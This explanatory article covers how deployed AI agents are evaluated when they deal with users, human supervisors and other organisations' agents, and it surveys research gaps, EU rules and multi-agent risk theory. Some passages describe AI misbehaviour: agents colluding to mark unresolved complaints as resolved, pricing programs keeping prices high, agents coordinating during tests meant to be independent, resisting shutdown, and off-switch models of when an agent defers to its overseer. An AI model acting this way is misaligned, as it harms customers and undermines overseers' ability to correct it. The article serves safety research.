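# Evaluating deployed AI systems in interaction with other agents and human operators

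## What an interaction evaluation measures

An interaction evaluation measures what an AI system can do and what effects it has, using a test whose result depends on what at least one other party, human or AI, does in response to the system. Most evaluations instead give one model a fixed set of tasks and score its answers. Interaction evaluations matter more now that companies use language models as AI agents, which pursue a task over several steps using tools such as a browser, a code shell or email. These agents deal with people who make requests of them, people who supervise them and, increasingly, agents that belong to other organisations.

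In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an online furniture shop uses an AI agent for customer service. A customer writes that her table arrived with a cracked leg and that she needs a replacement by Saturday. The agent can look up orders, write to customers, pay small refunds and order stock, and a supervisor at the shop must approve anything above a set sum. The replacement has to come from a supplier whose own AI agent handles orders.

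Before launch, the shop tested the underlying language model on 500 past customer messages, each with a known correct reply, and the model did well. Such a test would catch a model that misstates the refund policy or misreads a complaint, faults that would do harm in any deployment. But suppose this customer copies the wrong order number from an old email. The past messages all had the right number, so the shop never learned whether the agent would ask a question that leads a customer to notice the mistake. The agent then asks the supervisor to approve a replacement for the wrong table. A photograph next to the request shows a different table, but the supervisor has forty requests waiting and approves it after a glance. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that it is wrong.

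Other failures can occur between the shop's agent and the supplier's. The shop's agent writes that it would like a table by Saturday. The supplier's agent files this as an enquiry, replies that the table is in stock and waits for an order. The shop's agent records the reply as a confirmed sale. Nobody ships a table, although a grader who read either message alone would pass it. There are formal reasons why parts that pass their own tests can fail in combination. If both companies built their agents on the same model, both agents may also read "05/06" as the same wrong date, so that the supplier's check confirms the shop's mistake. This would be a correlated failure, in which several agents fail together because they share a model, a context or an environment. And if each agent's record improves whenever a complaint closes quickly, the two could start marking disputed claims as resolved while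 the customer gets nothing. This would be collusion, meaning unauthorised coordination among agents that benefits them or their task at the expense of others.

### The system and the people around it

The customer deals with a deployed system, which is the model together with its tools, instructions, interface and safeguards, as people use it. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* that the model's name is not enough to identify what was tested, since memory, retrieval, tool wrappers and the software that coordinates the steps can all change the score. If the shop kept its model but enlarged the photograph on the supervisor's screen, its rate of wrong approvals might change. The shop could not learn that rate from the model's system card, the developer's published report on the model's tests and safeguards, because the developer wrote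 it without knowing the shop's screen. Security also depends on more than the model. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, a report on a workshop at the Brookings Institution, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) count the model, the software around it, the tools, the interfaces and the environment as separate layers of an agent's security. They leave open whether strength in one layer can make up for weakness in another.

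The customer is a user, a person who uses the system to get their own task done. The supervisor is a human operator, a person who directs, supervises or approves the system's actions and can step in. Some AI companies also use "operator" for the business that deploys a model, which in this case would be the shop, but here the word always means a person. One person can fill both roles, as a programmer does who asks a coding agent for a repair and then approves each command it runs. The roles still need to be measured separately. A test of the user's side measures whether the customer got her table and whether the agent misled her, while a test of the operator's side measures whether the supervisor noticed the wrong order number in time to stop the purchase. A fluent, confident message may well satisfy the customer and make the supervisor less careful.

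Responsibility for testing is divided along the same chain. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of a cloud provider that offers a basic model to another firm for use in education. The provider has to check that the model suits education and the ways people are likely to use it there. The firm that adapts the model and offers it to students has to check the whole assistant again in that setting.

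### What makes a test interactive

Xuan and colleagues treat any evaluation as a mapping E: X → Y, where X is the evidence the evaluator accepts and Y is the set of possible judgements, such as a score, a ranking or a pass. In an ordinary test X holds the final answer, while in an interactive one it holds a trajectory, which records what the system observed and did, how its tools and other parties responded, the resources its steps used and the outcome. The procedure E must also change, because somebody has to decide which features of the trajectory count. A long conversation alone therefore does not make an evaluation interactive.

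On this account, a setting is interactive if the system acts in a loop with something outside itself, its earlier behaviour partly determines what it meets next, and that dependence matters to the judgement. A scripted dialogue of any length is not interactive, because the later prompts stay the same whatever the system answers. A model's private reasoning is not interactive either. A very short task can be, if the result of one tool call changes what the system faces afterwards. This definition includes tests in which an agent deals only with a website or an operating system. An interaction evaluation in the narrower sense needs another party who responds.

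*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls an evaluation interactive if it follows how a model's behaviour develops with a responsive user, or if it measures how the interaction affects the user over time. The paper treats the difference from static testing as a matter of degree. By this standard, a study that recruits hundreds of people to rate single replies is still static. An automated test can be interactive if it includes a simulated user, which is a language model instructed to play the human side, and the simulated user adapts as a person would.

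### Three layers, and a gap between them

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind included tests with people in a wider evaluation scheme that draws on safety engineering. Engineers who dealt with hazardous materials in tightly constrained processes used to examine how each component could fail and treat the combined results as an assessment of the whole system. That method fails when software and people can affect one another in many ways, and Weidinger and colleagues argue that this is now true of generative AI.

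Their scheme has three layers. The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, including its outputs, training data and filters. The human-interaction layer covers the people who use the system, how using it affects them and how well they perform with it. The systemic-impact layer covers society, the economy and the natural environment, as well as smaller settings such as a clinic that adopts an AI tool.

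Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation to illustrate the three layers of evaluation. A capability test can count how often a model produces false statements. Whether those statements mislead anyone depends on who reads them, in what setting and whether the application labels synthetic content, so measuring this requires a study of people. Damage to public trust in shared media also depends on institutions such as fact-checkers, and only research on the wider system can detect it. Each layer adds context to the same risk, and researchers can work on all three at once. The layers also overlap. A tester who tries to get a model to give dangerous instructions learns about its capability from the output and about human interaction from how much effort it took. Weidinger and colleagues counted published evaluations and found them concentrated at the capability layer.

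The scheme has no obvious place for two agents that deal with each other. The exchange between the shop's agent and the supplier's agent fits poorly in the capability layer, even if the supplier's agent is treated as part of the environment, because testers there mostly examine a system in isolation and the supplier's agent changes its behaviour in response to the shop's. The human-interaction layer fits better, but Weidinger and colleagues state that evaluation there "always requires human participants". The systemic layer covers effects that emerge from many systems together, such as a loss of variety in ideas when everyone relies on similar models, and a mix-up over one table is too small and local to belong there.

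Xuan and colleagues avoid the difficulty by sorting tests by whether the system deals with tools and environments, users, other agents, or a hybrid of these with memory and changing conditions. This gives a separate category to multi-agent evaluations, which are interaction evaluations in which two or more AI agents affect one another. The furniture shop is a hybrid because the customer, the supervisor, the supplier's agent and the stock records all affect one order.

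The demand for human participants also raises the question of whether simulated users can replace them. Weidinger and colleagues judged in 2023 that methods for simulating participants were too immature to support decisions about AI development, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues accept them for some purposes. The two positions are closer than they look, because the usefulness of simulation depends on what an evaluation measures. A simulated customer can show how an agent behaves over twenty turns, but not how those turns affect a real customer. Measuring that effect requires a human-in-the-loop evaluation, an interaction evaluation in which a real person takes part in producing or checking the result.

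### Outcomes that a tester can measure

The most direct measure is the joint outcome, the result all parties reach together rather than the score of one part. For the shop, this is whether the right table reached the right customer by Saturday. Weidinger and colleagues cite work on programming that compared the output of a person working with an AI system to the output of two people working together. Accurate content does not guarantee a good joint outcome. A tutoring agent that gives a student a flawless solution may still have failed as a tutor. *Interaction Readiness* (2026) treats fitness for such a role as something to test separately from accuracy, and applies the idea to real conversations between university students and an AI tutor.

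Complementarity is a stricter standard. It holds when a person and an AI system together do better than either alone. If h is the share of cases the person gets right alone, a the share for the system alone and j the share for the two together, complementarity requires j to exceed both h and a. Suppose the supervisor alone decides 85 of 100 refund claims correctly and the agent alone decides 90, and that with the agent's proposals in front of her the supervisor gets 88 right. The shop might report an improvement from 85 to 88, though it would have done better to leave the agent alone. When a system proposes and a person decides,

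j = a + c − s,

where c is the share of all cases in which the person corrects a wrong proposal and s the share in which she overturns a right one. Here she corrected 4 of the agent's 10 errors and spoiled 6 of its correct decisions. Had she corrected 6 and spoiled 2, the pair would have reached 94, and the arrangement would have been complementary. A comparison with two people working together, as in the programming research, cannot settle this, because it leaves out how the AI system does by itself.

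Error detection and correction should therefore be measured separately. Xuan and colleagues contrast a coding agent that uses a brittle patch to pass its tests with one that isolates the fault and recovers when tests fail. Both may get the same final score. A tester can tell them apart by deliberately introducing problems, such as ambiguous instructions, misleading feedback or a tool that fails halfway. The shop could plant a wrong order number in a customer's first message and record who notices it, after how many steps, and whether the agent has already paid for the wrong table by then. Timing matters because, as Tabassi and colleagues warn, agents can act faster than people can review or intervene.

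AI systems affect some people who never use them. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a model's biased judgement and unintentionally makes a discriminatory hiring decision. The rejected applicant is harmed, but a survey of users would not reach her, and the user may be entirely satisfied. A tester has to measure whether the model's text changed the decision, because the user could have ignored it even if it was biased. Ibrahim and colleagues note that once experiments with people have linked a pattern in the model's output to such changes, a cheaper static test for that pattern can replace some later studies.

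Effects can also change over repeated contact. Weidinger and colleagues cite research on a platform where people practised the board game Go with an AI teacher. It found that the players' skill and style changed, and that the changes persisted after the sessions. Harm can build up the same way. Ibrahim and colleagues describe people who talk to an AI companion daily for weeks or months and whose mood and decisions may shift even though each reply passes a standard safety check. A test that stops after the first reply misses harm from a pattern of individually harmless replies, as well as troubling behaviour that appears only after several turns.

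### Kinds of evidence

Every method of studying these outcomes involves a trade-off between realism and control. Xuan and colleagues see no balance that is best in all cases, and ask testers to state which deployment conditions they reproduced and which they left out. Readers need that information to judge external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the test conditions.

Theory costs little and gives complete control, but it is only as realistic as its assumptions. Laboratory experiments with several AI agents usually run in a sandbox, a closed test environment whose actions are meant to have no outside effects. Researchers can repeat one encounter many times and vary a single condition, though agents may learn to exploit quirks of the artificial world. Simulated users make large numbers of conversations affordable and can replace people whom a real study might hurt, but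 Tabassi and colleagues call current simulations of people poor proxies. Controlled trials with human participants can show what caused what, but they are expensive, and with few participants they can miss small effects. Trials in live environments are more realistic but less controlled, and they expose real people and property to the system's mistakes. Records of everyday use capture natural behaviour on a very large scale, but they are mostly available only to the companies that hold them, and they seldom isolate causes. Incident investigations reconstruct failures that had real consequences, often in detail, but because they start from cases that went wrong, they cannot show how often similar encounters go well.

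## How little published testing covers interaction, and why

Published tests of AI systems seldom involve a person, and those that involve several AI agents nearly always take place in a sandbox. Since 2023, researchers have measured this across safety evaluations, research papers on generative AI, papers that evaluate AI agents, and safety benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a set scoring method). The percentages vary a good deal, partly because each group counted different things.

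### What the counts found

In a 2023 Google DeepMind survey, 85.6% of safety evaluations of generative AI were at the capability layer, 9.1% at the human-interaction layer and 5.3% at the systemic-impact layer. The survey accompanied the three-layer scheme and listed every such evaluation that Weidinger and colleagues and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. They did not claim that the list was complete. Each evaluation had to include either a set of inputs with a metric or a method such as a user study, and its publication had to report results for a generative AI system. Each counted once, so a small set of prompts carried as much weight as a long study with human participants. The survey is now mainly useful as a historical baseline from before AI agents came into wide use.

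Few research papers cover what happens after release, either. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used a language model to help class 1,178 of them as work on safety and reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. About 4% of the corporate papers and 6% of the academic ones matched.

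Those are shares of all the papers on generative AI, not of the 1,178 safety papers. The companies' share is 67 of 1,527 papers, and the universities' is 217 of 3,578. The two totals add up to far fewer than 9,439 because Strauss and colleagues gave each institution credit only for its share of a paper's authors. If two of four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

However, a keyword search identifies papers by topic and reveals little about their methods. A fixed set of exam questions about finance would match, while a trial in which programmers worked with an AI assistant might not. The search terms for behavioural risks included "reward-hacking", in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. A developer can study this during training without any users. In a side analysis that addressed methods more directly, Strauss and colleagues asked two language models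 to sort the papers on testing and evaluation. They estimated that only 15% to 35% dealt substantively with deployed systems, for example through user studies or live monitoring. The estimate is rough because both models left many papers unclassified. The dataset also excludes system cards.

*The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers on agent evaluation published between January 2023 and April 2025. Of these, 83% used technical metrics, such as task success or speed, and 30% used human-centred metrics, such as trust or ease of use. Only 15% used both, and 5% followed a system over time.

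The paper's breakdown by type of author does not fit these totals. It gives technical metrics in 96% of academic papers and 87% of industry papers, both higher than the overall 83%. For human-centred metrics it gives 34% and 57%, both higher than the overall 30%. If every paper belongs to one group or the other, the overall share has to lie between the two. The figure for papers with both kinds of metric fails a similar check. If a share T of papers has technical metrics and a share H has human-centred ones, the share with both must be at least

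T + H − 1.

At least 30% of the academic papers (0.96 + 0.34 − 1) and at least 44% of the industry papers (0.87 + 0.57 − 1) must therefore use both kinds of metric, yet the paper reports 15% overall and does not explain the discrepancy. The appendix gives some percentages of all 138 screened papers and others of only the papers that qualified, so the paper may have mixed the two, but that is a guess. Technical metrics are the more common kind in both versions. The 15% figure bears most directly on interaction, but it deserves little weight.

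In their review, Jafari Meimandi and colleagues counted a paper as human-centred even if a language model stood in for the human. If any of those papers used only such stand-ins, real people took part in fewer than 30% of the evaluations. The reviewers also coded papers on coordination among agents as technical. A thorough multi-agent evaluation would therefore have raised the technical share, so the review cannot show whether such evaluations are rare.

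A later survey suggests that they are not, at least in safety research. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, sorted 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026 into ten categories of risk. The largest category, with nine benchmarks, dealt mainly with risks between agents, such as collusion and leaks of private information. Memory came next with seven, and no benchmark had robustness as its main subject.

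These nine benchmarks lack realism because they all run in sandboxes and give the agents a fixed, limited set of tools. None tests a system in live use or measures how one agent's error spreads through a production system. Six of the nine measure only safety, so they cannot distinguish a safe group of agents from one that refuses to do any work. Only two had passed peer review by early 2026, compared with five of the seven memory benchmarks.

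Lack of realism is common across the field. Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 use ordinary sandboxes and four run real tools in containers, which are more realistic isolated environments. One uses a language model to imitate the tools, and one uses live systems. Li and colleagues report that more realistic benchmarks find higher rates of unsafe behaviour than less realistic ones do for similar risks. If so, sandbox results may make agents look safer than they are. But the benchmarks also differ in their tasks and scoring, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the setting.

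The survey has its own weaknesses. One author assigned the risk categories, and nobody repeated the work independently. Three language models reviewed the 450 entries in the table of risks and proposed no change to 99.1% of them, but Li and colleagues warn that this figure probably overstates the reliability because the models could see the existing answers. The survey also excludes tests that measure only how well agents perform, and it has no category for tests with people. Its six benchmarks on loss of human control all test the agent's tendencies, such as resisting shutdown, rather than how well a human operator supervises it.

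The counts suggest that few tests involve people. Safety research includes a fair number of tests with several agents, but they provide little evidence about agents that hold real permissions and meet other companies' agents.

### What developers report in system cards

A developer may release a model without running any of the benchmarks that researchers have built. The system card is the obvious place to check which tests it did run. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay published on 26 August 2026, Anderson (2026) claims that system cards contain almost no multi-agent evaluations. Anderson is a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which works on cooperation among AI systems. The two exceptions he names are some basic tests of multi-agent capability in Anthropic's card for its model Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, a simulated market in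 which agents run competing businesses.

The claim is plausible, and Anderson follows the field closely, but it is not a survey in the usual sense. He does not list the cards he examined or say what he counted as multi-agent, so readers cannot tell, for instance, whether he would include a test in which one agent hands parts of a task to copies of itself. The claim will also soon be out of date, since developers issue new cards with each major model, and it cannot cover any that appeared after August 2026.

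System cards also don't contain everything that a developer publishes. Anderson draws on a separate Anthropic report with experiments on groups of agents, including one in which agents with conflicting instructions shared a codebase. Anthropic had therefore studied interaction between agents in more depth than its cards suggest. The cards are a poor measure of how much testing a company does, though a better one of what it presents to customers and regulators as the basis for a release.

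Single-agent and multi-agent tests have also become harder to tell apart. Anderson describes recent cases in which agents coordinated during tests that were supposed to be independent. A developer can unintentionally create a multi-agent system by running many copies of a model side by side, even if it records each run as a separate single-agent test. A count based on test designers' intentions would miss such cases.

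### Cost, pairings and metrics

The most familiar explanation for the shortage of tests with people is that they are slow and expensive. A developer can run a fixed set of questions on a new model overnight, but a trial with people needs recruitment, consent, payment and often weeks of contact, by which time the developer may have a newer model ready. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that because such studies are expensive, they suit narrow questions better than broad testing. They add that current platforms mostly support single sessions, so researchers who want to follow users for months have to build much of the apparatus themselves. Ethics also limits this testing, since researchers cannot simply expose vulnerable people to a chatbot to find out whether it harms them.

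None of these sources measures how much cost reduces testing. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a finding that about 9% of papers at AAAI and NeurIPS, two large AI conferences, involved data from human participants between 2021 and 2023. This shows that such work is uncommon in the field as a whole but doesn't explain why. The best figure on cost covers the time needed to test with software, not with people. Li and colleagues report that ToolEmu, an early benchmark in which a language model imitates an agent's tools, takes about 15 minutes where a real sandbox takes about eight hours. But for 31.2% of the failures ToolEmu flagged, human reviewers did not confirm a real risk.

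The counts fit an explanation based on cost. Researchers have produced a fair number of tests of AI systems interacting with other software, nearly all of them in environments that cost little to run. Tests with people are scarce, and studies that follow people over time are scarcer still. Simulated users are a cheaper substitute. This evidence is circumstantial, since ethical limits would produce much the same pattern, but cost is still better supported than most of the alternative explanations. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues reply that early tests with people can save time, because a company that discovers a problem with trust before launch avoids reworking the product later, but they don't measure that saving either.

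Another explanation is that there are too many combinations to test. With n different agents, the number of possible pairs, including pairs of identical copies, is

n(n + 1) / 2.

Thirty agents can form 465 pairs, counting each agent paired with a copy of itself. If each agent comes in four versions, with different tools or instructions, the 120 resulting systems can form 7,260 pairs. The number of combinations is far higher for groups of three or more. The furniture shop would also have to consider that its agent may be the buyer in one exchange and the seller in another, and that suppliers can replace their agents without telling anyone.

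The arithmetic shows that nobody can test everything, but testers can take a sample, as they already do with people, who vary at least as much. Suppose that more than 5% of suppliers' agents would reliably cause the mix-up in which an enquiry is taken for an order. If the shop tested its agent with 60 of them chosen at random, the chance that none would cause the mix-up is below 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. A company that can run 500 past messages through a model can easily run 60 short exchanges.

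To test a sample of pairings, the shop needs access to the suppliers' agents or realistic copies of them, and its results go out of date as those agents change. A sample of pairs could also miss a failure that depends on a rare combination of three systems. Finding no failures would therefore be weak evidence that none exist. These limits may discourage testers, but no published study shows that they do, and nine multi-agent benchmarks exist despite them. It remains conjecture that the number of pairings explains why there is so little testing.

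The shortage of standard metrics is better documented. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues found that 72% of technical metrics referred to formal benchmarks, while only 18% of human-centred metrics used a validated instrument, such as a questionnaire that earlier research had checked. A team that wants to measure whether people trust its agent to the right degree may have to devise its own measure. Interaction between agents is also hard to measure. Li and colleagues cite one benchmark in which a language model acting as judge could not reliably detect collusion, so the benchmark had to measure how far the agents' decisions fell short of the best available ones.

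It is less clear that this shortage causes the neglect. Standards usually follow use, so a field that runs few tests with people will have few standard ways to run them. Single-agent safety testing also lacks an agreed metric. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four single-agent benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, a statistic that equals 1 when all rankings agree and 0 when they show no agreement. They obtained 0.10, with no statistical evidence of agreement (p = 0.94), though some disagreement was likely because the four benchmarks test different risks. Researchers have built dozens of single-agent benchmarks without settling what a safe agent is or how to score one, so the lack of an agreed metric seems unlikely to be the main thing that stops others from testing interaction.

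### Data, incentives and responsibility

Outsiders cannot see most of the records that companies hold of how people use their AI systems. Strauss and colleagues list conversation logs, safety incident reports and internal test results among the data that companies do not share. Outside researchers work with public incidents and a few collections of chats. Some of these collections hold millions of conversations, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that they are self-selected and may not resemble ordinary use. Companies have reasons to withhold data, including their users' privacy and the risk of lawsuits.

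Unequal access to usage logs restricts research on everyday use, but it explains less about why other kinds of interaction evaluation are rare. A university without private logs can still recruit a hundred people to use a public chatbot and record what happens, or connect two commercial agents and watch them negotiate. The companies that have the data also published a smaller share of papers on high-stakes deployment than the universities did.

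Developers do not hold all of the data. According to Strauss and colleagues, Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for studying conversations, covered people who used Anthropic's own app but left out businesses that built products on its models. At the furniture shop, the record of what the supervisor approved, how long she looked at it and which table arrived may exist only in the shop's systems. The shop has little reason to publish this record, and a researcher might not think to ask for it.

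Commercial incentives may explain why companies publish little testing of interaction. Strauss and colleagues argue that a company has little to gain from research that could reduce sales, invite regulation or help a plaintiff. They cite lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and press reports that Google DeepMind held back research for competitive reasons. The lawsuits show that companies have something to lose, and the press reports concern research in general, but neither shows that a company decided against studying interaction because it feared the result.

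Universities published about 2.3 papers on generative AI for every corporate one. They published 53 on misinformation to the companies' 8, and 53 on medical settings to the companies' 9. On accuracy, which covers hallucinations and coding errors, the count was 28 to 24, so relative to their total output the companies wrote about twice as much on this subject as the universities. That is what one would expect if companies preferred research that improves a product to research that questions its effects, though the numbers are small and come from keyword searches. But fear of losing customers cannot explain why only 6% of the universities' papers dealt with high-stakes deployment, because universities sell no chatbots.

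In agent evaluations, however, industry papers used human-centred metrics more often than academic ones, 57% against 34%, according to the breakdown by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues. Inconsistencies in that breakdown make the exact figures doubtful, and the industry sample included white papers, which companies often write to promote a product. Still, a company that needs customers to adopt its agent has a commercial reason to find out whether they like it, though not whether they trust it too much. Incentives may therefore influence which aspects of interaction companies study more than whether they study interaction at all.

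Strauss and colleagues also blame an intellectual tradition of concern about existential risk, which they say led researchers to treat the model itself as the source of danger and to neglect the products built around it. That may describe some of the early work on alignment, the effort to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend. But people with this concern need not prefer to test models alone. Anderson worries about the same catastrophic risks and concludes that evaluations should pay more attention to groups of agents.

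Divided responsibility would best explain the furniture shop's case. The model's developer never sees the supervisor's screen, and the shop may have no one on staff who can design a trial. The supplier is responsible for an agent that the shop has never seen. Each could reasonably think that testing the combination is someone else's job. Strauss and colleagues note that when another company uses a model through its programming interface, responsibility for safeguards passes to that company. They found little or no published research on how well such companies carry it out. The legal division of duties is documented, but no one has measured how often divided responsibility leaves a test undone.

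### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes between providers, which develop an AI system or have it developed and put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, which use the system in their work. The Act's main duties on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in recruitment, credit scoring and education, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products.

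The provider of a high-risk system must test it before sale and design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The design must enable the people in charge to override or stop the system and to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. After sale, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority they need. It must also monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions, report serious problems and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

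On paper, this division covers much of what an interaction evaluation would measure, but the Act does not require a trial that counts how many planted errors real supervisors catch. A provider might argue that a clear display and a stop button meet the design requirement, and a deployer might point to a training course. The provider's monitoring also depends partly on data that only deployers have.

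Most of these duties have yet to take effect. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duty to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, including through adversarial testing, has applied to their providers since August 2025, so for now the Act requires testing of the model more firmly than testing of the people and systems around it.

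The furniture shop would probably remain outside the high-risk rules even after 2027, since answering complaints and ordering tables are not listed uses. The same is true of many customer-service agents. The law cannot explain the older counts, because its duties did not yet apply when researchers wrote most of those papers. The later dates could lead companies to postpone tests they would otherwise have run, but that is speculation.

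### Two replies

Some of the apparent neglect may reflect what companies publish rather than what they test. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not represent industry practice, since many companies keep their methods private. Businesses routinely try out software on a fraction of their customers and seldom write a paper about it. One of the paper's own examples supports this explanation. The paper says the AI drive-through ordering system that McDonald's developed with IBM was evaluated too narrowly, but McDonald's was testing it on real customers and ended the test after errors that included an order with 260 Chicken McNuggets. The test was a kind of interaction evaluation and produced a useful result, but someone reviewing the literature would learn of it only from the news.

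The reply is a good answer to the claim that companies do not test interaction, but a weaker answer to the claim that the public knows little about the results. A customer choosing between two agents cannot use a test that the seller keeps private, and nobody outside the company can check whether the test was any good. Even if the furniture shop ran an excellent trial with its own supervisor, the next shop to buy the same agent would have to start again.

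The other reply is that testing the single model should come first. A model that invents refund policies will do so in every shop that uses it, so one test by the developer can save thousands of businesses from each having to find the fault. Recruiting 200 people to talk to an agent makes little sense if it cannot look up an order. When a model is faulty, testers also cannot easily tell whether a bad outcome came from the model or from the interaction. Weidinger and colleagues want more tests at the other layers, but still call capability evaluation critical as an early sign of harm. Work on single agents is also far from finished. No benchmark in the survey by Li and colleagues was mainly about robustness, and 24 of the 40 measured safety without measuring whether the agent was useful.

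This is a good argument about where to begin, but it justifies delaying the later tests only if they take place before people come to depend on the system. Single-model testing has no natural end at which a developer would turn to them, because each new model restarts the sequence. The three-layer scheme doesn't set this order, so a developer could test a model's knowledge of refund policies while a small group of supervisors tries out the approval screen with an older model.

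Developers have also begun to train models for interaction, which weakens the case for leaving interaction tests until last. Anderson reports that OpenAI trains agents to work under another agent that assigns tasks, and that the company believes this training helped make its agents more willing to defer to one another. Testing one of these agents alone would miss that willingness, because it appears only when another agent is present.

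## What theory predicts when tested parts are combined

Some properties of a system's parts carry over to the whole. If none of a shop's agents can send money, no group of them can. Many other properties do not carry over, because a test of one agent usually holds its surroundings fixed, and in a combined system those surroundings include the other agents. For example, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe two simple pricing programs that reacted to each other on Amazon in 2011 until both priced a biology textbook at $24 million.

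Simple pricing rules can produce such a result. Suppose one seller's program always undercuts its rival by 1%, while the other always charges 25% more than its rival, perhaps because its owner would have to buy the book before reselling it. Either rule gives a sensible price if the competitor's price is fixed. Together they multiply the price by 0.99 × 1.25 = 1.2375 in every round, so a $50 book passes $24 million after 62 rounds.

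A group can also do things that none of its members can. Hammond and colleagues describe narrow AI tools that plan research, predict the properties of molecules or synthesise chemicals. Together they could design dangerous new compounds, although each would pass a safety test that checked whether it could do so alone. Combining agents can also make a system safer, for instance when one agent catches another's arithmetic mistakes. Testers therefore have to check whether each property still holds when the agents are combined.

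### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of agents by the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways to reach it. In a small experiment, the researchers trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving conventions, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. Copies without this training failed to clear the road in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised pair failed in 31. The experiment shows that two drivers can each follow valid rules and still block an ambulance, but it doesn't measure how often this would happen on real roads, because the researchers built the clash into the training.

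Conflict, in a broad sense, occurs when agents with different but partly overlapping goals miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Examples include wars, lawsuits, and an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. The assistant is loyal to its user, but different users may want incompatible things, so making every agent loyal to its own user cannot prevent conflict.

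Hammond and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations as an example of collusion, or unwanted cooperation. Adaptive pricing software raised margins by 9% in markets with more than one station and by 28% in markets with exactly two. They take this as strong evidence that the programs learned to keep prices high at customers' expense. They say programs can collude even when their developers don't intend it.

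Miscoordination is expected to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and predicting one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more capable agent is better at pursuing a goal that clashes with other people's interests. A developer who tests groups only on shared tasks could see steady improvement and miss any rise in conflict or collusion.

Any of these failures can arise through seven risk factors, which the table below illustrates with hypothetical cases from the furniture trade.

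| Risk factor | Meaning | Hypothetical case |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something relevant that another does not | The supplier's agent has a reason not to mention that a table is damaged stock |
| Network effects | A small change in some agents or connections alters the whole group | One software update cuts off fifty shops' agents at once |
| Selection pressures | Training and users' choices favour undesirable behaviour | Shops keep the agents that win disputes, so aggressive agents spread |
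| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops | Two ordering agents each treat the other's purchases as rising demand |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make credible promises, or make promises that are too rigid | The supplier's agent won't reserve a table before payment, and the shop's agent won't pay before a reservation |
| Emergent agency | The group acquires a goal or an ability that no member has | Agents that each shorten one step of the complaints process together steer customers away from complaining |
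| Multi-agent security | Connections between agents create new routes for attack | A malicious instruction in one supplier's message passes from agent to agent |

Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the list is incomplete and that its entries overlap, and the evidence for those entries is uneven. To illustrate network effects, they had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. The share of factual questions that the model could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. If each rewrite lost the same proportion, the loss was about 6% per rewrite, which someone testing a single rewrite might well accept. They offer no case study of emergent agency and know of no clear example among advanced AI agents.

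### Two agents and one off switch

AI safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it allows people to correct it or switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed why an agent might accept this even if it could refuse. The agent can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. Acting has a value u, the same for the person and the agent, but the agent is unsure what u is. Switching off is worth 0. If the person knows u and always chooses well, waiting gives u when u is positive and 0 otherwise. Waiting is then never worse on average than the other options:

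E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0).

For example, an agent that considers an action equally likely to gain 3 or lose 2 expects 0.5 from acting at once. It expects 1.5 from waiting, because the person would stop the action in the bad case.

Real overseers make mistakes, which gives waiting a cost. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, assume that the person approves the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u/β)), where a larger β means a more error-prone person. If the agent's estimate of u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the agent is corrigible exactly when

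|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

An agent with more doubt about its action is readier to wait, and one with a less reliable overseer is less ready.

Agrawal and colleagues then add a second agent. In their example, each agent controls an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager can stop either. If both campaigns run, they share a budget and their combined value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent estimates the mean value of its own campaign at 0.48 and the other's at −0.48, with σ and β both equal to 1. Since 0.48 is below the threshold of 0.5, either agent would wait if the other were off. The table shows what the agents expect from each combination of choices, with agent 1's figure first.

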